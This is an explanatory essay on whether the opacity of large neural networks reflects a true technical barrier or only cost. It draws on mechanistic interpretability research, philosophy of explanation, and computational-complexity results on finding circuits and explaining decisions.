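# Is the Opacity of Large Neural Networks a Technical Barrier or a Cost Problem?

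## What is hidden in a network whose every number can be read

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training process, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of these numbers. Their developers can read every one, but nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, a condition researchers call opacity.

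People disagree about what prevents us from understanding large neural networks. Some think the only obstacle is expense, and that with enough computing power and labour, people could follow every step and give every part a meaning. Others think that something besides money is missing, or that no explanation a human could grasp exists. Most of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the research field that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

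### Parameters, activations and neurons

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. A neuron's output is its activation, which changes from input to input.

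Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. One run through all the layers, from input to output, is called a forward pass. The layers before the last one are called hidden layers. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that they are called hidden because the training data specify what the final layer should produce but not what each earlier layer should do. Training produces an arrangement that works without anyone assigning each hidden neuron a job, so anyone who wants to know what a given neuron contributes has to find out afterwards.

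An IBM explainer compares the parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to 577 spreadsheets in a fixed order, with one small number in every cell. Activations appear only when a query passes through the spreadsheets. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens working from the weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

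### Two neurons and four inputs

The chapter's opening example is small enough to explain completely. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Written out in full, these formulas contain nine parameters: four input weights, all equal to 1, biases of 0 and −1 for the two neurons, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. For the input (1, 1), the sum is 2, so h1 = 2 and h2 = 2 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. The table shows all four inputs, and its last column shows the output if h2 is forced to zero.

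| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y with h2 forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The neuron h1 counts the inputs that are on, and the neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on, so counts of 0 and 1 pass through unchanged and a count of 2 drops to 0.

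The arithmetic for (1, 1) is a trace, the complete record of the activations and operations that led from one input to one output. The account of counting and subtracting is an explanation. The trace alone shows that the answer is 0. With the explanation, a reader also knows why, and can work out that changing the weight of −2 to −1 would make the output 1 whenever at least one input is on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the trace as a limiting case, which they call the "straightforward explanation". They note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is available for a network of any size, but it is typically a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They tie understanding to compression, meaning a short description that exploits regularities.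 Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate the idea with tic-tac-toe, which allows 255,168 different matches but needs only three rules for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably compact way to judge a position in the board game Go, although trained networks judge positions well enough to beat world champions.

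In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical or numerical operations that carry out the procedure. The small network computes whether exactly one input is on. Its procedure is to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are, and its operations are multiplications and additions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that, for a large network, people know essentially everything about the operations but mostly don't know the procedure.

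The small network is easier to read than a trained one because Goodfellow and his co-authors chose its parameters by hand. They caution that training would usually not find such clean whole-number solutions.

### Faithful explanations and how to test them

One could also describe the same network as subtracting one input from the other and dropping any minus sign. This description gives the right output for all four inputs, but the network doesn't work that way. A network that did could add the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Its outputs would match the table, so comparing the two networks on these four inputs would not tell them apart.

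We can test an explanation of a network by intervening, which means changing or deleting an internal activation and checking whether the explanation predicts the effect. If h2 detects "both", then forcing it to zero should spoil the answer only for (1, 1), and the last column of the table shows that it does. In the subtracting network, forcing the second neuron to zero would spoil the answer for (0, 1) instead.

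Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if the intermediate values it gives closely match the network's own activations, layer by layer, over a stated set of inputs. This is a stronger requirement than producing the same outputs. An explanation that is faithful over one set of inputs can be wrong for other values. For example, the small network also outputs 1 when given 0.5 and 0.5, although neither input is on, so "exactly one input is on" is a faithful explanation only if the inputs are limited to 0 and 1.

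Researchers run the same kind of test on large models. They can edit a component's activation during a run, or record activations from one prompt and insert them into the run for another, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives an example. It reports a feature, a pattern of activations across many neurons, that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on a picture of it. When researchers amplified the pattern and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the pattern influences what the model writes in the direction the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would predict, but much weaker evidence that the label describes everything the pattern does.

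Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine mentions "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off. A deletion that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the part was idle. The two-neuron test also carries over only partly, because the investigator could try every input in that test, and nobody can do that for a language model.

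### From two neurons to a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The fragments need not be meaningful units. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, transforms these lists, and uses the last one to compute a probability for every possible next token.

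Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the architecture in a form that interpretability researchers still use. Every token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own list. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything that earlier layers have contributed. Two sorts of layer do the work:

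- Attention layers consist of several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. In a sentence about baseball, such heads can bring the context to the word "bat" and so settle which kind of bat it is.
- MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") consist of neurons much like h1 and h2, and they process each token's stream separately. A single MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

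The stream is therefore crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all of them pass information through it. This crowding is one reason to expect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a neuron may not have a single meaning.

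Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, use the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". If a model continues with "basketball", its parameters must somewhere store an association between Jordan and basketball. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, write that transformers store much of their factual knowledge in MLP layers, but that how they do so remains unclear. So instead of probing trained models, they construct MLPs that store a given list of facts and prove that the construction works. They can explain the networks they built, but a trained network may store its facts differently.

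Every step uses the same kind of arithmetic as the small network. A person with enough time and paper could carry out a forward pass by hand and record every intermediate value.

### A black box that anyone can open

"Black box" is therefore an odd name for a neural network. The phrase ordinarily means a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inside is not, and the inside of a neural network is more accessible than almost anything else in science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that measurements of it are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and researchers can intervene at any point.

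An early case shows why the name is still partly apt. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee, and one day it swerved as it approached a bridge. Pomerleau had programmed the system himself and could inspect everything in it. But according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he found the fault only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. It had been using the roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and the appearance of the bridge disrupted this.

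Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first comes from companies and states keeping systems secret, which disclosure would fix. The second comes from many people lacking the technical training to read code, which teaching would fix. The third arises from the character and scale of machine learning itself, and it persists even for an expert with full access, as Pomerleau had. The dispute over expense concerns only this third kind, so it would remain even if a company published every parameter of its best model.

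### One output, one ability, the whole model

"Explaining the network" can mean explaining a single output, such as why the model continued a particular prompt with "basketball". It can also mean explaining an ability, such as how the model recalls the sport of any athlete, however the question is worded. Or it can mean explaining the whole model, including everything it can do and would do.

With four possible inputs these demands are nearly the same, but in a large model they differ. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, so a correct explanation of one output may fail for the next prompt. Explaining many of a model's abilities doesn't explain the whole model either, because nobody has a full list of them. Elhage and colleagues remark that users and developers routinely discover new capabilities, some harmful, years after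 a model's training. Keller and Eisenmann judge that the methods in use in 2026 typically explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough to steer a model away from a topic, but guaranteeing that it will never do a particular thing requires a far more precise one.

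### Four possible answers

Suppose that someone asks for an explanation and doesn't get it. There are four possible reasons.

- Impossibility: no method could give the explanation, whatever the resources. Imagine asking for a one-page rule that yields every number in a city's telephone directory. If the numbers were handed out at random, there is no such page to find.
- Intractability: a method exists, but the resources it needs grow so fast with size that no budget suffices. Consider finding the best seating order for a row of wedding guests by trying them all. Ten guests allow about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check in a moment. Thirty guests allow about 2.65 × 10³², and a machine that checked a billion every second would need more than eight million billion years.
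- Missing method: no known procedure gives the explanation, so more money spent on present procedures would not produce it. In 1790 anyone could see and copy every sign of an Egyptian inscription, and no sum spent on copying would have bought a translation. After Jean-François Champollion worked out the script in the 1820s, translation became a matter of scholars' time.
- Expense: a known procedure would give the explanation, and only its price stands in the way. Scanning every page in a national library is like this. Twice the pages cost about twice the money.

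Impossibility, intractability and a missing method are all technical barriers, but they differ greatly in strength. A discovery can supply a missing method, as it did for hieroglyphs. An intractable problem can still be solved in small cases, and sometimes in larger ones if people accept a rougher answer. If a problem is impossible, people can only pose a different one. Lillicrap and Kording thought more than one of these barriers might apply to trained networks. They wrote that a future "intermediate language" might describe the networks compactly, or that a meaningful understanding might be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof. They also allowed that some more capable entity might understand a network that humans never could, so the impossibility would depend on who was trying to understand it. Anthropic used the language of cost when it called finding a full set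 of Claude's features "cost-prohibitive" with its 2024 techniques.

Whether the obstacle is technical or a matter of resources may well depend on what is being explained. Tracing a single output takes only resources, and few of them, because running the model already produces the numbers. That doesn't show whether more computation would be enough to explain the procedure behind an ability, or the model as a whole. A person can consistently hold that explaining one output only takes resources, that explaining an ability requires a better method, and that no human will ever hold an explanation of the entire model in mind.

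## The argument that opacity is only a matter of expense

The case for the cost view starts from facts that nobody disputes and adds two assumptions that many researchers do dispute. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its parameters and activations.
2. Every output results from finitely many steps, and a computer can record each of them.
3. Each unit of the network, or some combination of units that researchers can recover, has a meaning that a person can state.
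4. Explanations of the parts combine into an explanation of the whole.
5. So only the amount of work stands in the way of a full explanation.

Premises 1 and 2 are trivially true. A forward pass is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, and an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. Many chatbots choose at random among the most likely tokens, but an operator can store the random numbers too. It follows that an operator can always record a trace, but as the two-neuron network showed, a trace can explain very little.

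Premise 3 is trivially true on one reading, because anyone can "state the meaning" of a neuron by writing out the formula that produces its activation. But this only repeats the trace. For the argument to work, the meanings must be much shorter than the computation, remain accurate when researchers intervene on the network, and be recoverable. If meaningful combinations exist but nobody knows how to find them, the obstacle is a missing method. If finding them requires a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, the task is intractable. In either case, the conclusion that opacity is only a matter of expense fails.

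Premise 4 is just as substantial. Someone who knows only that h1 counts the inputs and h2 detects "both" can't predict the output of the two-neuron network, because it also depends on the weight of −2. If that weight were −1, both descriptions would still be true, but the network would compute something else. Larger networks have far more of these relations. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, which makes about 2.3 million neurons and 2.6 trillion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but someone still has to find out which ones do.

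Experiments on trained models have given mixed results for both assumptions. People also defend and attack them on general grounds.

### Gurnee against Bowman

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, come closest to defending the whole argument. They searched seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to particular features of a text, such as whether it is Python code. In an appendix, they explain why they expect such work to succeed eventually. They believe people can fully interpret networks, and even reverse-engineer them, with about as much effort as it takes to interpret biological systems.

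Gurnee and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution. Neither natural selection nor training favours designs that are easy to understand. But organisms have limited energy and space, store their genes in DNA and build with proteins, and these constraints led to recurring designs that biologists learned to recognise. Networks are also constrained, for example by their number of parameters and the algorithms their architecture can represent, so Gurnee and colleagues expect recurring designs there too. They concede that most of the detailed successes had come from small models while the largest models were growing much faster. They answer that cells, genes and brains also once looked irreducible, and that networks are easier to study because researchers can run any experiment quickly and measure everything exactly.

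The analogy gives good reason for optimism but weaker reason to think that expense is the only obstacle. To decode genes, biologists had to discover the double helix and the genetic code and invent DNA sequencing, rather than just spend more on the methods of 1900. They still can't completely explain a single cell. If understanding networks takes a comparable effort, some of it will presumably go into discoveries that money can't guarantee. Gurnee and colleagues call superposition perhaps the most significant obstacle to interpreting neurons. Even when a neuron seemed to have a single meaning, they had no method that could establish this conclusively.

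Bowman (2023) stated the opposite view in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. A large model has hundreds of billions of connections and uses some of them many times while processing a single piece of text. He wrote that any attempt at a precise explanation of its behaviour is therefore "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand".

The number of connections doesn't establish this by itself. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet engineers predict its behaviour from its temperature and pressure. Bowman's conclusion also assumes that an accurate account of a model would have to mention a large share of its connections separately. "Grokking" gives some reason to doubt this assumption. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a process in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples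 abruptly starts to handle new ones correctly, typically as its internal complexity falls. Training can evidently replace many stored examples with something more compact, at least in some networks.

Lillicrap and Kording thought the comparison with a gas was misleading for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while every neuron may be different. They also argued that much of what people know doesn't compress. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general rule yields these facts, so any system that knows as much as a person has to store them one by one. They noted in 2019 that engineers could not readily shrink networks that classify everyday photographs to fewer than about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the shrunken networks were not understandable.

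This is a strong argument that a full account of the information stored in a language model must be very long, but a weaker one that the procedure for storing and retrieving that information must be complicated. No rule generates the numbers in a telephone directory, for example, but readers can find any of them because the names are in alphabetical order. Nobody can tell from general considerations whether a trained network stores its information separately from the procedure for using it in this way.

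### A method for networks of any size

*Neurons to Words*, by Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025), gives the most literal version of the cost view. They claim that their method, which uses a language model to describe another network's activations, can interpret networks of any architecture and size "given sufficient computational resources". To test it, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy. Its first layer turns an image into 1,568 activations. They replaced each activation with one of five letters, standing for levels from zero to very high, and trained a language model to convert the string of letters into a list of shapes, such as one corner and two diagonals.

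The training data consisted of 15,000 artificial images, made up of seven kinds of shape, and 100 digits that the researchers labelled by hand. Puglisi and colleagues tried two language models, and both reached 80 percent accuracy on new artificial images. The results on real digits were worse, and one model's output listed as many as 14 shapes for a single digit.

The test falls far short of supporting the claim. Puglisi and colleagues chose the seven shapes after inspecting the layer, so they assumed that its activity had a meaning people could state, and they supplied the vocabulary. The descriptions also concern what is in the image. After one layer, the activations still contain much of that information, and a language model could learn to identify shapes from them without learning what the network uses to tell a 3 from an 8. Interventions could have distinguished these possibilities,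 but Puglisi and colleagues report none.

Another problem is the difference in size. Going by its dimensions, the layer has 656 parameters, while the smaller of the two language models has 7.3 billion. More computing power would allow a larger interpreter, but it wouldn't provide the right words to describe the later layers of a language model, where nobody has a list of shapes to start from.

### The white box argument

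The "white box" argument often comes up in this dispute, but it concerns how easily AI can be controlled, not why networks are opaque. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, introduced it in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), and she and Quintin Pope used it again to support optimism about control in the essay "AI is easy to control". The argument is that developers can read and change every parameter of a network at almost no cost, whereas people who want to influence a brain have no direct access to its connections. The essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, according to Steven Byrnes's more pessimistic reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

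*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* took the argument to be about understanding, and objected that there is a "huge gap" between having a network's weights and knowing what is going on inside it. It granted that people can probably work this out eventually, but argued that interpretability research was moving too slowly. A reply in the discussion, apparently from Pope, corrected this reading, saying that the white box point was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability.

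During training, a computer calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the result, and makes it. This requires access to the parameters, as in premise 1, but it doesn't require any unit to have a meaning that a person can state. Developers have trained networks this way for decades without being able to explain them. So even if Belrose and Pope are right about control, their argument doesn't support premises 3 and 4.

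### Reading the trace

Suppose someone tried to get an explanation from the first two premises alone, by reading the trace. For each token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second without a break would need about 4,400 years for a single token and about 1.3 million years for an answer of 300 tokens.

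Getting through these operations faster would not by itself explain the answer. A computer performs them in a fraction of a second, and a reader who lived long enough to finish them would have only the trace. To explain the answer, she would have to sort the operations into groups and work out what each group does. Premises 3 and 4 amount to the assumption that she could.

The computer scientist Edward Lee gives the example of a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans. When a rejected applicant asks why, the bank provides a trace of the network's computation that is several gigabytes long. The trace is complete and accurate, but the applicant can't tell from it whether income or address decided the outcome, or what to change before applying again.

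A defender of the cost view could reply that the bank should pay for more analysis. For one refusal, that may well work. The bank could run the application again with a higher income and see whether the decision changes, which costs little and gives the applicant something to act on. But neither this test nor a longer trace would explain how the network weighs income against everything else in other people's applications.

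### A microprocessor and a worm

In 2017 Kording and another neuroscientist, Eric Jonas, tried their field's methods on a system that people already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, and used a simulation that gave them every connection among its 3,510 transistors and the state of each transistor at every moment. The simulated chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

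Jonas and Kording then treated the chip as neuroscientists treat a brain. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game, such as Donkey Kong, but not the other two. These transistors perform generic operations that the game happens to need, and are not specific to it. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no meaningful connection with brightness. The methods revealed a lot of structure, but nobody could have learned from it how the chip fetches and executes an instruction.

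The study is no evidence that chips are impossible to understand, since engineers designed the 6502 and the enthusiasts who built the simulation had worked out its circuit from photographs. Textbooks can explain such a chip because they use the right concepts, such as logic gates, registers and instructions. More recordings, analysed in the same way, wouldn't have produced those concepts, so the obstacle in this case looks more like a missing method than expense. The study is open to fair criticism as a model of science, because Jonas and Kording applied a fixed set of standard techniques, whereas a working scientist would use each result to design the next experiment. This criticism gives the cost view little support, however, because an investigator who has to think of the next experiment is still looking for a method.

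The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a closer parallel in that nobody designed it. The usual laboratory form has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections among them, and decades later nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from the map. A wiring map leaves out how strong the connections are, and often whether they excite or inhibit. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues reported stimulating individual neurons and recording the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals did not spread as the wiring predicted, and the chemical signals outside the map accounted for part of the difference.

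Models of the worm have improved since. In December 2024 a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, which couples a detailed model of 136 neurons to a simulated body and surroundings. The simulated worm zigzags toward food much as a real one does. The wiring map alone didn't supply the strengths of the connections, so the team had to adjust them until the simulated activity resembled recordings from living worms. No simulation published by then had reproduced the animal's full range of behaviour.

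The worm is weaker evidence against the cost view than people often suppose, because researchers never had the equivalent of premise 1 for it. They had a diagram without the numbers, while those who study a neural network have every number. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses the cleaner case of an artificial network whose connections, neurons, learning rule and entire training history are all available. In one encouraging example, a network of 5,000 neurons, the pattern of connections kept all the activity within six dimensions, so six numbers could replace 5,000. A statistical method found those dimensions from the network's spontaneous activity.

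That network was linear, however, so it lacked the thresholds that keep a neuron such as h2 off until both inputs are on. Its connections also had a simple structure. The example shows that a compact account of thousands of parts can exist and that researchers can find it without inspecting each part, but there is no guarantee that the same is true of a language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not agreed on a common framework for describing what happens inside a model.

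### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

The philosopher Paul Humphreys analysed opacity in computer simulations in 2009. He defined a process as opaque to someone who doesn't know all of its relevant elements, and essentially opaque to someone who, given their nature, can't know them all. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif stresses that opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a knower.

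Whether a language model meets Humphreys's definition depends on which elements are relevant, and the definition doesn't specify that. If all 140 billion operations are relevant, the model is essentially opaque to every human, and no amount of money will change that. If a few hundred features account for an answer, a person could learn them in an afternoon.

Greif sorts the views in the literature by whether opacity can be overcome. Some treat it as a technical problem that computational methods can in principle solve. Others think it is essential, because of either a feature of all computation or one specific to certain systems, such as deep networks.

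The argument from computation in general starts from computers' ability to model almost anything with the same few basic operations. A single multiplication therefore has no more meaning than a letter of the alphabet. Greif contrasts this with painting, where a single brushstroke may represent an object. On this view, we can't learn what a network's activity is about even by knowing all of its operations.

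The argument is sound as far as reading the arithmetic goes, but interpretability researchers also show a network many texts or images and note which ones activate a given pattern. This gives them the outside information that Greif says an interpretation needs. Letters also form words, and premise 3 allows for this by including combinations of units. Greif's comparison explains why single operations mean nothing, but it doesn't settle whether networks contain anything like words.

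Greif also discusses the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between ignorance of how a network operates and ignorance of what it has learned to represent. In an example from particle physics, the computer scientist Pierre Baldi and his colleagues trained networks in 2014 to detect signs of new particles in simulated collisions. Physicists usually give such programs informative quantities they have already calculated, like the mass of a particle that decayed before it could be detected. The deep networks did almost as well without these quantities, so they had evidently found something equivalent in the raw measurements.

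A full trace would record how such a network reached each output, but a physicist would still have to match some pattern of activations to a physical quantity to learn what the network had found. In Boge's terms, premises 1 and 2 settle the how, while premise 3 is only a prediction about the what. In practice the two overlap somewhat, since researchers test a proposed meaning by intervening in the network's operations.

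To find out which property of neural networks makes them opaque, Anders Søgaard, who works on both language technology and philosophy, takes a model that people find easy to understand, such as a small decision tree (a branching series of questions leading to an answer), and adds one property at a time. He argues that size makes a model opaque, while continuous values, nonlinear functions and internal variables with no assigned meaning don't make a small model opaque. Nobody can say in general why a tree with millions of questions gives the answers it gives. How training produced the parameters is opaque for a different reason. Networks are trained on small batches of data whose order affects the result, which makes even a network with two parameters opaque in that respect.

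In Søgaard's account, size makes a network's outputs hard to explain because people can hold only so much in mind. Spending more doesn't raise that limit, so the role of size doesn't support the view that opacity is only a matter of expense. The remedy he describes is to approximate the large model with a smaller one, which becomes less faithful as it gets smaller.

His test also doesn't account for how much of a model each answer uses. A balanced tree with a million end points reaches every answer after about 20 questions, so a person can easily follow any single answer. Most networks of the kind described here use nearly all their parameters for every token. Size may therefore be enough to make either model opaque as a whole, but a network's single answers are also harder to follow than a large tree's because the network spreads each computation across its parts.

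Lillicrap and Kording set a test for the intermediate language they hoped for. People should be able to use it to write a program that constructs a good Go player or image recogniser directly, without training one. The standard is demanding but clear. Goodfellow and his co-authors met it for two neurons, and Dugan, Garcia and colleagues met it for layers that store a given list of facts. Nobody is close to meeting it for a whole language model. In the meantime, Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the training procedure, which people understand and which can fit in fewer than 100 lines of code. Engineers can use that code to produce another network, but it doesn't explain why a particular network rejected someone's loan application.

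### One mind or many checks

Humphreys had set a less demanding standard in 2004, under which a process is transparent if someone can break it into modular steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. People can meet such a standard together. Mathematicians rely on the classification of finite simple groups, though about 100 authors wrote the original proof, which is more than 10,000 pages long, and hardly anyone has read it all. No engineer knows every transistor in a current processor either. Each team knows its own block and what the neighbouring blocks require from it.

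By this standard, Gurnee and Bowman could both be right. A research community might reverse-engineer a language model piece by piece and produce an explanation that no human could understand as a whole.

But proofs and processors are easy to divide into parts because people built them from parts with stated functions. Since a trained network has no such statements, researchers would first have to find parts that a person or program can check. They would then have to check how the parts interact, because a thousand correct descriptions of individual parts can still miss a combination that causes a failure. Anyone who relied on the result would also have to trust the checkers, many of which would be computer programs.

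An explanation of this kind might satisfy someone who wants assurance that a model will never take a certain action, but probably not someone who wants to understand how the model works. Anyone asking whether money would buy a full explanation must first decide whether one person has to be able to understand all of it, or whether it is enough that each part can pass a check.

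## Mathematical results on how hard explanation can be

Checking an explanation part by part requires finding the parts first. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest group of neurons that still gives a network's answer when she switches off all the others. She could try every group. Each neuron is either in or out, so a network of 20 neurons has 2²⁰ groups, about a million, and a computer that tests a billion groups per second can test them all in about a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 585 years for 64 neurons and about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe, for 100.

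With 20 neurons, the task is only a matter of computing time. But every extra neuron doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more neurons in the same time. With 100 neurons, the task is intractable with this method. A faster method might skip most of the groups. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies when such methods can exist.

### How computer scientists classify hard problems

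A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that takes n³ steps for n neurons needs a million steps for 100 neurons, while trying every group of those neurons takes about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time method.

The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however hard it is to find one. Researchers call the hardest of these problems NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that this can't happen, but decades of work haven't produced such a method, and most researchers assume that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. Three related classes also come up in work on explanation:

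- coNP is the mirror image of NP. A computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, such as a counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ includes questions like "is there a group of neurons that works for every input?", where even checking a proposed group can be hard.
- #P consists of counting problems, such as how many groups work.

People who face an NP-hard problem can sometimes accept an approximate solution, such as a group slightly larger than the smallest, or look for a quantity that stays small in practice. Suppose a town council wants to put cameras at ten of the town's 1,000 junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten junctions, but a known method needs only about 2¹⁰ steps per street. Researchers call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, because the running time grows exponentially only with the small number, here the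 ten cameras. They believe that no such method exists for the similar-looking problem of finding ten people among 1,000 who all know one another, and they call problems of this kind W[1]-hard.

### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to explanations of single decisions. They considered three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output: decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin; linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold; and multilayer networks, which have hidden layers of ReLU neurons. Their results, with a loan application as the example, are as follows.

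| Question about the decision | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k entries reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer entries settle it, whatever the others contain? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of entries settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
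| How many ways of completing a half-filled form lead to approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a linear model, each entry shifts the total by a fixed amount, so a computer can find the smallest change that reverses a decision by ranking the entries by their effect and flipping the most important ones. This method fails in a multilayer network, where the effect of one entry depends on the others. An engineer can even build a multilayer network that approves exactly the forms that solve a given logic puzzle, because neurons can work as logical operations. The neuron h2 in the two-neuron network works as a logical AND, and a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) works as a logical NOT. Counting the forms that such a network approves would therefore also count the puzzle's solutions.

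Some questions are hard to answer even for models usually considered easy to understand. Finding a smallest set of input entries that determines a decision is NP-complete for ordinary decision trees. Counting how many ways of filling in the remaining entries lead to a given decision is #P-complete for linear models, although a fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks.

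The hardness results hold even for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer classification of problem difficulty, Barceló and colleagues also found a difference between shallow and deep networks. For example, the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if numerical precision is limited and an unproven assumption about the finer classes holds.

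For multilayer networks, these results support the claim that explanation is intractable, but only when the answer must be exact and come with a guarantee. The bank can still test with little computation whether a higher income would have changed the decision, but proving that no smaller change would have worked is much harder.

### Finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about the inside of a network. They defined a circuit as any subset of a multilayer network's neurons, together with the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are switched off. The table gives the difficulty of two versions, one requiring the same output only for some known inputs and the other for every possible input.

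| Question about the neurons | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Are some k or fewer sufficient on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would deleting some k or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Would fixing some k or fewer at a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Would copying in k or fewer activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
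| Do some k or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the deletion of any k or fewer from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | polynomial | open |
| Which neurons are active on examples of a concept and inactive on other examples? | polynomial | open |

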